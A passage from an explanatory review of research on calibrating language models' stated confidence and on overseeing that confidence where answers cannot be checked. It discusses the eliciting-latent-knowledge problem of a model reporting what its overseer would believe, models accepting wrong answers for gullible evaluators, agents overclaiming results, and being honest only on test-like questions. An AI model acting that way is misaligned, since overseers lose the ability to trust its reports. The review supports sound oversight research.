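| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

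In the smaller model, the two versions of CALIBER were about equally calibrated on mathematics, but the swapped version's calibration error was nearly twice as large on SimpleQA. An overseer who compared them only on the familiar mathematics questions would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Finlay and colleagues suggest that judging a question before answering it teaches the model to use signs of the question's subject and difficulty, but they have not tested this directly. All the models in the table answered about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and even the best-calibrated one was badly overconfident.

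Chandak and colleagues tested whether calibration carries over to more distant subjects. They trained OpenForecaster on questions about the news, then tested it without any news passages on SimpleQA, GPQA and the broad exam questions of MMLU-Pro. Calibration improved on all three. They suggest using this improvement to reduce false statements, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with less than 10% confidence.

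In their experiments, a change in question format was a greater obstacle than a change in subject. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no forecasting questions and another on 20,000 open-ended ones, then tested both on open-ended questions. Before this training, the model scored −0.009 on their Brier-type measure, where higher is better. Yes-or-no training raised the score only to 0.004, while open-ended training raised it to 0.086. Open-ended training alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They trained the final model on both types of question.

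AI agents use tools over many steps, which adds other sources of error, such as a failed search early in the task. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarize an agent's run with 48 statistics, such as how certain it was in its first step and how its certainty changed from step to step. A simple linear model converts these into a probability of success. They trained this calibrator on a mixture of datasets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of difficult tasks that was not in the mixture, where it had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared. They argue that simple calibrators transfer more reliably than complex ones. But the linear probe in Damani and colleagues' study was also simple and transferred poorly, so which signals a calibrator uses probably matters too.

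### Harder questions

When Damani and colleagues repeated their HotpotQA experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model was better calibrated on other subjects than on HotpotQA, with an expected calibration error of 0.17 compared with 0.23. It was also slightly more accurate on the other subjects. Distance from the training data therefore can't explain all of the calibration error.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested the effect of difficulty on a larger scale. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on competition mathematics and evaluated it on eight mathematics datasets and eight others. Accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 23 points on MinervaMath and by 52 on NQOpen, a set of factual questions.

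On the eight datasets other than the mathematics tests, the trained model's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31. Always stating 65% confidence, the model's average accuracy on the mathematics tests, would have given a lower average error of 0.26.

The grading may explain some of the 52-point gap. On NQOpen, an answer counted as right only if it matched a listed answer after minor changes such as removing punctuation, so the test could have marked some correct answers wrong. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the model was also overconfident by 29 points on a set of reasoning puzzles with its own grading rules.

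Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the model's habits before reinforcement learning. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. If the model writes a confidence value cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the training signal for that value is

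πᵢ × (expected reward for cᵢ − average expected reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model writes either "95%" or "20%". The expected Brier score is 0.41 better for "20%". If the model writes "20%" half the time, the training signal favoring it is 0.10, but if the model writes it 2% of the time, the signal is 0.008, about 13 times weaker. A strictly proper reward can therefore leave a model overconfident for a long time because the model rarely tries low numbers.

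Their remedy, CalibSFT, gives the model a different starting point:

1. Have the model attempt each training problem 50 times and check the answers.
2. Give each response a target halfway between the share of attempts that succeeded and whether this response was right (1 or 0).
3. Choose equal numbers of responses for every target value, so that low and middling numbers are as common as high ones.
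4. Fine-tune the model on these targets, and on the reasoning and answers of the correct responses only. Then begin reinforcement learning.

The table shows the results of RLCR with and without this step.

| Test | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CalibSFT then RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CalibSFT then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| MinervaMath | 52% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
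| TriviaQA | 55% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 32% | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| NQOpen | 23% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Average of eight mathematics tests | 65% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Average of eight other tests | 44% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The new starting point cut the error by about 40% on both groups of tests. Some of the gain on the puzzles came from accuracy, which rose from 32% to 42%. The method also halved the average error of a Gemma model on six of the tests, so the effect isn't specific to Qwen. But a large gap of 31 points remains on NQOpen, where the model would state an average confidence of about 55% on questions it gets right 24% of the time.

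### The hard-easy effect

People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested for this effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across all the tests, the models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam, where their accuracy averaged 59%, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

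These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, in which little but the difficulty changes. From a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability for any guess. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the real probability was 10%. With wider margins, they tended to be underconfident.

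The effect was much weaker in models trained to reason at length. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as the best achievable probability fell. A value of 0 means that confidence fell by the same amount as that probability, and a value of 1 means that confidence didn't change. The average was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. Claude Haiku 3, an older Anthropic model, scored almost exactly 1, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05. So the effect is avoidable when the difficulty is visible in the question, as it is here, but the difficulty of an unsolved problem may not be visible.

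The simplest explanation, which Michael and colleagues favor, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated model can show the effect for this reason. Suppose half of the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The model can tell which kind it faces only 75% of the time. When a question looks hard, the chance of success is

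0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90% = 45%.

Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, but can judge difficulty only by how a question looks. Three-quarters of easy questions look easy, three-quarters of hard questions look hard, and the training set has equal numbers of each. The model is then right on 45% of the training questions that look hard and 75% of those that look easy. If it states these two numbers as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on the training questions, and no other numbers would score better. But on hard questions alone, its average confidence is 52.5% while its accuracy is 30%, and on easy questions alone, its average confidence is 67.5% while its accuracy is 90%.

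More training on the same mixture would not correct this. The model needs either a better way to recognize hard questions or a training mixture that resembles the questions it will face. If uncheckable questions are harder for the model than its training questions, an overseer should expect it to be overconfident on them. Uncheckable questions aren't necessarily harder, though, since a question can be uncheckable just because nobody has had time to look up the answer.

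### A skill of self-assessment, or just lower confidence?

Calibration training may teach a model a general skill of assessing its own answers. Signs of error such as a vague memory, a skipped step or a plausible alternative occur across subjects, so a model that learns to notice them should be better calibrated in every subject. The training may instead mainly teach the model to state lower confidence. This would improve its ECE on any test where it used to be overconfident, which includes most hard tests.

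ECE alone cannot distinguish the accounts. Damani and colleagues' linear probe, fitted to HotpotQA answers, had an ECE of 0.12 on SimpleQA, much better than RLCR's 0.34, but its ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.81. This is probably because the probe gave low confidence on both tests, which was close to the model's accuracy on SimpleQA (12%) but far below its accuracy on CommonsenseQA (91%). The probe's AUROC was about 0.5 on both, so it separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance would.

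In Finlay and colleagues' comparison, CoCA-lite shows the same thing at a higher level of confidence. CoCA-lite is a simplified version of an earlier method, CoCA, and has the model state its confidence only before reasoning. The table compares it with CALIBER in the 30-billion-parameter model.

| Test | CoCA-lite accuracy | CoCA-lite ECE | CoCA-lite AUROC | CALIBER accuracy | CALIBER ECE | CALIBER AUROC |
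|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (familiar) | 83% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 82% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | 61% | 0.19 | 0.57 | 58% | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.18 | 0.50 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.76 | 0.49 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.67 |

On mathematics, the two methods have the same ECE. But CoCA-lite's AUROC is close to chance, and its calibration errors on all four tests are what a model would get by stating about 80% confidence every time, which happened to be close to its accuracy on mathematics. Checking the AUROC on familiar questions would have warned an overseer before the model was tested on SimpleQA.

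CalibSFT, the first stage of Wang and colleagues' method, clearly lowered the model's confidence. On subjects other than mathematics, CalibSFT alone, before any reinforcement learning, reduced the average ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model was better calibrated on average but worse at recognizing its own errors. On GSM8K, where it got about 95% right, it became far too cautious, and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. Reinforcement learning then corrected this on GSM8K and raised the AUROC on the other subjects to 0.71.

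There is also evidence that models learn to tell their right answers from their wrong ones on new subjects. Training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with RLCR raised its average AUROC on six other subjects from 0.54 to 0.68, which uniformly lowering its confidence could not do. Two other models had similar gains. CALIBER's late estimate also tended to improve on its early estimate on new subjects. In the smaller model, the late estimate was on average 5 points higher when the answer was right and 4 points lower when it was wrong.

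Each account explains a different part of the results. Models become somewhat better at ranking their answers within a new subject, although less so on GPQA and SimpleQA. Most of the drop in ECE could come from lower average confidence, which doesn't adjust enough when the difficulty changes.

A model's confidence scores can rank its answers well and still give an overseer the wrong probabilities. If a model correctly assigns 90% to half of its answers and 50% to the other half, changing those scores to 45% and 25% would leave its AUROC the same but make its average confidence 35 points too low. As with a probe's scores, correcting the scale requires a sample of questions whose correct answers are known.

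The ranking also has to be good enough to use for choosing which questions to answer. Wang and colleagues calculated what share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate below 20%, if it could decline the rest. They set the confidence threshold using questions with known answers. On subjects other than mathematics, no threshold met the error limit for the model trained with RLCR alone, so it would have had to decline every question. The model trained with CalibSFT before RLCR could answer about 20% of the questions. A perfect ranking would have allowed 55%.

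### When the checkable questions become too easy

Calibration training needs wrong answers as well as right ones. If a model gets a fraction a of its training questions right and always states that fraction as its confidence, its Brier score is a(1 − a). If it knows exactly which answers are right, it can score 0. Learning to recognize its errors can therefore lower its score by up to 0.24 at 60% accuracy, but by only 0.02 at 98%. When every attempt at a question succeeds, stating 100% confidence earns the highest reward, so training only on such questions would teach the model to be certain.

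Researchers already have to filter or rebalance checkable questions to train calibration. Finlay and colleagues trained on problems that a weaker Llama model solved no more than 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues collected 1.8 million responses to competition problems, but 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1 because the model solved the problem every time or never. After they balanced the targets, 34,900 examples remained. A stronger model would fail on fewer of the problems, and the checkable questions that remain difficult for it may be few or unusual.

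One way around the shortage is to create artificial uncertainty by making a model unsure about questions it could otherwise answer. The overseer still has the answer key, so she can score the model's confidence as usual. Damani and colleagues did this by removing paragraphs from HotpotQA, which should have left the model unsure of many answers.

Chance can also create uncertainty. In another of their experiments, the model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown odds and had to predict the next one. After training with RLCR, it was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. LifeEval could supply similar training questions, although Michael and colleagues used it only for testing. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 57% of the time on average, so the questions would remain uncertain for more capable models. The life tables also give the exact target probabilities,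 so the training signal would be much less noisy than one based on single outcomes.

It is less clear whether training on artificial uncertainty can teach a model to recognize its real mistakes. A model can tell from the prompt that a paragraph is missing or that a draw is random, but no such sign marks a misconception or a subtle error in a proof. The model could learn to lower its confidence when a document is missing and stay just as sure of its false beliefs.

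Damani and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging. On the four unfamiliar tests used on both models, the model trained on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs had an average ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.65, while the model trained on mathematics had 0.27 and 0.60. But HotpotQA is closer in subject to most of those tests than mathematics is, so the missing paragraphs may not explain the difference. A fair comparison would require two models trained on the same questions, one with paragraphs missing and one without.

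### Every test had an answer key

The experimenters had the answers to every question in these tests because they needed them to compute an ECE or an AUROC, so no result here measures calibration on an uncheckable question. Applying these results to such questions is an extrapolation, even when a method has succeeded on many new subjects. Most of the test questions are also practical to grade, because somebody had already worked out a short answer that a program or a second model can compare with the response.

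An overseer can detect some overconfidence without knowing the correct answers. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times, averaged its confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. When only one of the answers can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 100%, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded it. This check also works on unsolved problems, but it can't detect overconfidence in a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

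The hard-easy effect suggests the direction of the error, but the size of the error depends on the model's accuracy, which the overseer doesn't know. In Wang and colleagues' study, the model trained with RLCR stated an average confidence of about 75% on both MinervaMath and NQOpen, but got 52% of the answers right on one and 23% on the other. If the same model stated 75% on a set of unsolved problems, the overseer couldn't tell from that figure whether its accuracy was closer to 52% or 23%.

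## Could the training fail without anyone noticing?

A model could pass every test in the last section, with well-calibrated confidence on new subjects and harder questions, and still have learned either of two habits. It may state the probability it assigns to its answer, or the probability its overseer would assign. On questions that the overseer judges correctly, both habits produce much the same numbers.

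*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system operates machinery too complicated for people to follow, and it predicts what the vault's camera will show. Under some plans, the camera would show a diamond even though a thief had swapped the real one for a fake. To predict that picture, the system must represent the swap somewhere. Its owners could therefore avoid such plans if it truthfully answered "Is the diamond still there?" The obvious approach is to train it on simple cases, where people can see what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

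Christiano and colleagues describe two models that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts what the system represents into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and outputs that as its answer.

### Equal scores in training

The same thing can happen with confidence. Here are the probabilities that two models might give for a program being free of bugs:

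| Program | Model that reports its own belief | Model that predicts the overseer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with an obvious bug | 2% | 2% |
| Long, with a bug that no reviewer would find | 10% | 95% |

Both models get a Brier score of 0.0004 on the short program. On the long one their scores should be 0.01 and 0.90, but only someone who knew about the bug could compute them. If all the training programs are like the short one, the two models have the same accuracy, calibration error and AUROC.

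Labeling the long program makes matters worse if the overseer wrongly marks it as correct. The model that reported its belief then loses 0.81, while the human simulator loses 0.0025. Christiano and colleagues point out that any such mistake favors the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove formal versions of both points. If an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, then every model capable enough to get the best possible reward will say what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the training may still produce such a model. The proof of this second result assumes that training does not favor some equally capable models over others. It also covers only training that depends on a model's behavior,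 so it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

Real training tends to find some solutions more easily than others. The direct translator might be easier to learn, because the system has already worked out where the diamond is and only has to put it into words. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the Alignment Research Center's reply that translation could be harder for a system that represents the world atom by atom. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so their concepts are probably closer to ours than that. But they have also had a lot of practice predicting what people would write, so it is hard to say whether translating what they know or predicting what a person would say is simpler for them.

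Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable the models become. Their argument shows that good scores cannot rule out the human simulator, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

### When the overseer's mistakes can help

Calibration training could separate honest reporting from predicting the overseer's belief if it included questions that she would get wrong but that have correct answers from another source. Suppose the training data contain 100 long programs that the overseer has wrongly marked as correct. Each gives the model that predicts her belief an advantage of 0.8075 over the honest model. Someone then plants hidden bugs in other programs and labels those programs as buggy. Each of these gives the honest model an advantage of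 0.8925, so 91 of them are enough to outweigh the 100 mistakes.

This works only if the model can't tell the programs with planted bugs from the others. If it can, it does best by telling the truth about the planted bugs and giving the overseer's opinion about everything else.

The mistakes also have to be predictable to do this kind of damage. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a model gains no advantage by predicting the overseer's beliefs. A model that is certain of an answer will do best by stating 95% confidence, which makes it too cautious but not dishonest.

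Christiano and colleagues consider a similar plan for the vault. A trusted person operates the machinery, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the results herself. She might know many weaknesses in the camera's software and use one that an observer doesn't check. The observer would miss the trick, so a model that copied the observer would get the answer wrong.

Their objection is that a model could learn to imitate a better observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. That model would answer every training question correctly and still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands. Training on correct labels for questions that fool one person can teach a model not to copy that person, but it doesn't ensure that the model won't copy the best-informed person available. For the many uncheckable questions that people could answer only with a lot of work, a model that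 reliably predicted the best-informed person would be good enough.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to summarize a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. A supervisor who can't find out whether the study exists has to give a real summary and an invented one the same reward. Mason and Anand prove that training on this reward cannot teach the model to summarize the study if it exists and decline if it doesn't. But their proof considers only what the model learns from the unverifiable answers themselves, so it doesn't rule out that honesty learned on other questions carries over to these.

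They also asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers to questions about real and invented things, such as a made-up medical syndrome. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, which means confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Some of the invented things were chosen to sound plausible, so this reversal may be less common on ordinary questions.

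### Does honesty carry over?

Christiano has proposed an experiment that uses translation to test this. A language model has learned French and English, but its overseers speak only English. They can use a textbook and a dictionary to check its answers about French grammar and the meanings of words, but they can't check its answers about tone, such as whether a sentence sounds angry or sad. They train it on grammar and meanings, and then bilingual people who took no part in the training grade its answers about tone. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. If it answers badly, the likely reason is that the training didn't teach it to report what it had learned.

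Christiano expected training on grammar and meanings alone to fail, and suggested also penalizing answers about tone that couldn't be right. If someone asks whether the author is angry or sad, a reply that only translates one word clearly doesn't answer the question. Overseers could add more such checks, for example by asking about the same phrase in several contexts. The optimistic view is that staying plausible under enough checks is so hard that telling the truth may be the easiest way to do it. Christiano still put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%.

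A skeptic in the discussion that followed put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The skeptic argued that plausibility checks remove some bad policies but leave a range of others, because the training data is consistent with complete honesty, with being coherent but often wrong, and with everything in between. The skeptic added that when developers have rewarded models for plausible answers, they have usually gotten answers that were plausible but not necessarily correct.

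Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. For a method meant to work at any level of capability, Christiano wanted answers that reflect everything the model knows, which is much more demanding than being right more often than before. Another participant expected a result that would be hard to interpret, such as 17% wrong answers about tone after the plausibility training and 10% after training on correct answers about tone. The plausibility training might have left the model less honest, or the correct answers might just have taught the other model more about tone. Christiano would tentatively have called this a negative result.

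A positive result could also mislead. The internet is full of honest explanations of French, so the model could succeed by imitating them, but no such explanations exist for things that no person knows. Christiano suggested that a better test would be to train a model that plays a game like StarCraft to explain its play.

Researchers later tested something similar in reward models, which score responses during training. They trained Meta's early open LLaMA models to pick the better of two replies to ordinary instructions, such as naming Saturn's largest moon, then tested them on 69 other kinds of task. To separate dishonesty from ignorance, they counted only examples that a model could judge correctly after training on the new task.

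The 30-billion-parameter model got 85% of these examples right when the change was large but innocent, such as from English to Spanish or from arithmetic to university mathematics. It got 53%, about chance, when the change was meant to expose a wrongly learned lesson. One of these tests was *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The reward models seemed to prefer replies that resembled internet text, and this preference matched their choices better than following instructions did. Larger models did better on the innocent changes but not on the others.

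These are old models, and nobody asked them for probabilities, but calibration training could fail in the same way. An overseer who had tested only new subjects and harder problems would have seen the 85% and concluded that the training had worked.

Newer results are mixed. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that after general honesty training, a model's answers to oversight questions had an AUROC of 0.864. Prompting the model to be honest raised this to 0.884, just below the score of an observer trained for the task. So general honesty training can carry over quite well to oversight questions, at least where the experimenters know the answers.

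In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B during training how gullible its evaluator was. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one, depending on the evaluator described in the prompt. When the prompt after training described an evaluator who could not be fooled, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. The effect was unreliable, since three of the nine runs failed.

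The test is also easier than it looks. An evaluator who gives the model 0.5 for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting it already rewards the truth, so the model had practiced honesty in training and only had to do more of it. Harris and colleagues could also state exactly how gullible each evaluator was. To do the same, an overseer of hard questions would have to know where her own judgment fails, which is much of what she lacks.

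Models don't seem to become honest automatically as they become more capable. *K-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on real scientific requests and found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Two models with nearly the same overall score had overclaiming rates of 9.7% and 32.6%.

### Tests that resemble the real problem

Most tests of label-free methods use convenient data, in which truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages. They tested label-free methods, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS), and easy-to-hard generalization, in which a method learns from easy labeled questions and is then applied to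 harder ones. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

**Salient features other than truth.** In one experiment, researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem, along with a mention of a professor who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution, such as exclamation points, usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, so the drop seems to depend on how much the feature stands out to the model.

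Results were worse in a test on politicians' statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's predictions matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. A method that did this on uncheckable claims would give confident, consistent answers that reflected political leaning more than accuracy.

**Imbalanced data.** An overseer without labels can't ensure that half her examples are true. One test used sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them reached an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used those sequences, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.67 with the smaller one.

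Imbalance did not always hurt. On mathematics, CCS did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, and clearly worse when every one was right. The researchers found this surprising, and an overseer who didn't know whether her training solutions were mostly right or mostly wrong couldn't have predicted the effect.

**Questions without a decisive answer.** This test is the most directly relevant to confidence. The researchers combined solutions to school math problems with political claims about what ought to be done, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They had a language model rewrite the political claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong. A good method should give high scores to right solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and middling scores to the political claims.

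Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. To compare their confidence on the two kinds of claim, the researchers used the spread of the scores:

relative confidence = ½Var(M) ÷ [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(average of M − average of P)²]

Here M is the scores on mathematics, P is the scores on political claims, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The result is close to 100% if the mathematics scores spread widely and the political scores bunch in the middle, and 50% if the two sets look the same. The result was below 60% for every label-free and easy-to-hard method. If the two averages are equal, a result of 60% means the political scores spread 82% as widely as the mathematics scores, so these methods were about as confident about political claims as about mathematics.

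A low score can also mean that a method grouped all the political claims together, far from the mathematical ones. CCS partly did this, separating examples by their source dataset. Such a grouping is no more useful as a measure of uncertainty than being confident on both sides of a political question, though the two failures differ slightly.

The model contained the information needed to do better. A probe performed well when trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for every political claim, but this required someone to identify which claims had no answer.

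Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a probe on the label-free objective and the easy labeled questions together, hoping that each would correct the other's mistakes. They also combined up to 256 probes, hoping that some tracked truth, and weighted them by how much they agreed or by how well they did on the easy questions. On the politicians' statements, only ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the model's activations tracked accuracy more than political leaning. On the mixed dataset, however, one such ensemble was worse at mathematics, and none of the remedies reached 60% relative confidence.

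The researchers acknowledge that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic, and that their sharp differences made it easy for methods to sort examples by source. They didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, or models that deliberately interfere with the measurement. But the results are probably too favorable to the label-free probes, because the researchers, like Burns and colleagues, used labels to choose which side meant "true".

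The training can fail without anyone noticing. A method that looks good on school mathematics may fail on the questions it is meant for, and without an answer key the overseer sees only the confident scores.

### What is the right probability when there is no fact?

The target of 0.5 for political claims is a reasonable test for overconfidence, but it is a poor probability. Suppose a model judges three claims: that taxes should rise, that they should fall, and that they should stay the same. At most one can be right, so giving each 50% breaks the laws of probability. A 50% forecast also implies that a claim is as likely to be true as false, when a political claim may be neither.

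The Brier score can't settle the matter, because it needs an outcome y and there isn't one. The overseer has to choose what the number should mean, and she has several options:

| Meaning of the number | What the overseer scores it against | Best answer if 60% of people agree with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most people agree | The majority's verdict | Near 100%, if the model knows the majority |
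| Chance that a random person agrees | One person's verdict, chosen at random | 60% |
| Chance that the claim is true | Nothing, if there is no fact | None; the model should say so |

Scoring against a random person's verdict, as Tao and colleagues propose, also requires only one label per item. In one of their experiments, about 51 people had labeled each small, blurry photograph, and calibration error was measured against the full range of their opinions. Correcting for overconfidence with the majority's labels left an error of 4.3%. Correcting with one randomly chosen person's label per photograph left 1.5%, and using all 51 labels was no better. One label per photograph is enough because the noise in individual labels averages out over many photographs.

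For a claim about what ought to be done, this number reflects the views of the people the overseer asked. Asking people in a different country or decade would produce a different number. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) shows how easily predicting people's moral views can be confused with judging what is right. It applies internal coherence maximization, the label-free method described earlier, to moral judgments and reports an accuracy of 71.3% to 75.4%. That accuracy is measured against human labels, so it shows how well the method predicts what people approve of.

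A model can honestly answer with a prediction of people's opinions when asked how divided they are, but it should not do so when asked for the chance that a conjecture is true. It therefore has to recognize which kind of question it faces and say which kind of number it is giving. Training it on the share of people who agree, without that distinction, would reward it for treating factual questions as matters of opinion.

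### Checks that remain possible

An overseer can test for the human simulator by using questions that she gets wrong. The experimenters collect questions that they can answer and she can't, such as questions about programs with planted bugs or unpublished laboratory measurements. She and the model separately state a probability for each. The informative questions are those on which she is confident and mistaken. If the model's probabilities on these are close to hers and far from the truth, it has probably learned to predict her, although it might instead share her misconception. If they are close to the truth, it is at least not copying her.

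These test questions have to stay out of the training data, or the model may memorize the answers instead of learning to report its uncertainty honestly. They also have to look like the model's other inputs, because a model could be honest only on questions that look like tests. Even then, a good result doesn't rule out that the model is imitating someone who knows more than the overseer, such as the person who planted the bugs.

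Some checks don't require knowing the right answers. Anthropic uses scenarios from the MASK benchmark, described earlier, to catch models that contradict themselves under pressure. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's belief about an event from a large number of its responses, and compares this estimate with the probability the model states when asked once. The stated probability had over 90% of the full estimate's predictive performance in the best models, and much less in weak ones. Both checks can catch a model that states one belief and acts on another, but a model that gives the overseer's opinion in every setting would pass.

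*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the probabilities a model states with the choices it makes, on questions whose outcomes the researchers know. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 50% chance of having an infection, but recommends antibiotics mostly for those who turn out to have one. Its recommendations contain information that its stated probabilities leave out, so they weren't based on a belief of 50%. According to the paper, passing this test doesn't prove that a model is reporting truthfully.

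Internal signals can add evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks a model whether it lied in its last message and uses a probe to read its activations as it answers. The probe's median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements, was 0.82 across the models tested. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which probes recovered correct answers from models that gave wrong ones. As with the probes described earlier, using these on questions the overseer can't check is an extrapolation.

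Another idea is to change the model's internal state and see whether its report changes. A report that stays the same however the internal state changes can't be based on what the model represents. This works better as a test than as a reward. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reports that vary with the internal state, and gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit what a person would see.

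Finally, an overseer can record the model's answers and probabilities and pay to have some of the answers checked later. How many she needs to check depends on how rare the failures are. If 1% of the answers are confidently wrong in a way she would have accepted, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If the rate is 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 for the same chance.

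She can find more errors for the same money by checking the answers that look most suspicious. Mason and Anand tested this with budgets that covered 10%, 20% or 30% of a model's answers. Choosing answers by how uncertain the model was at each word caught errors better than choosing by the text alone, by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. The signal was misleading for invented citations, which the models wrote with more certainty than real ones. Suspicious answers are a biased sample, so she still needs the random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong overall.
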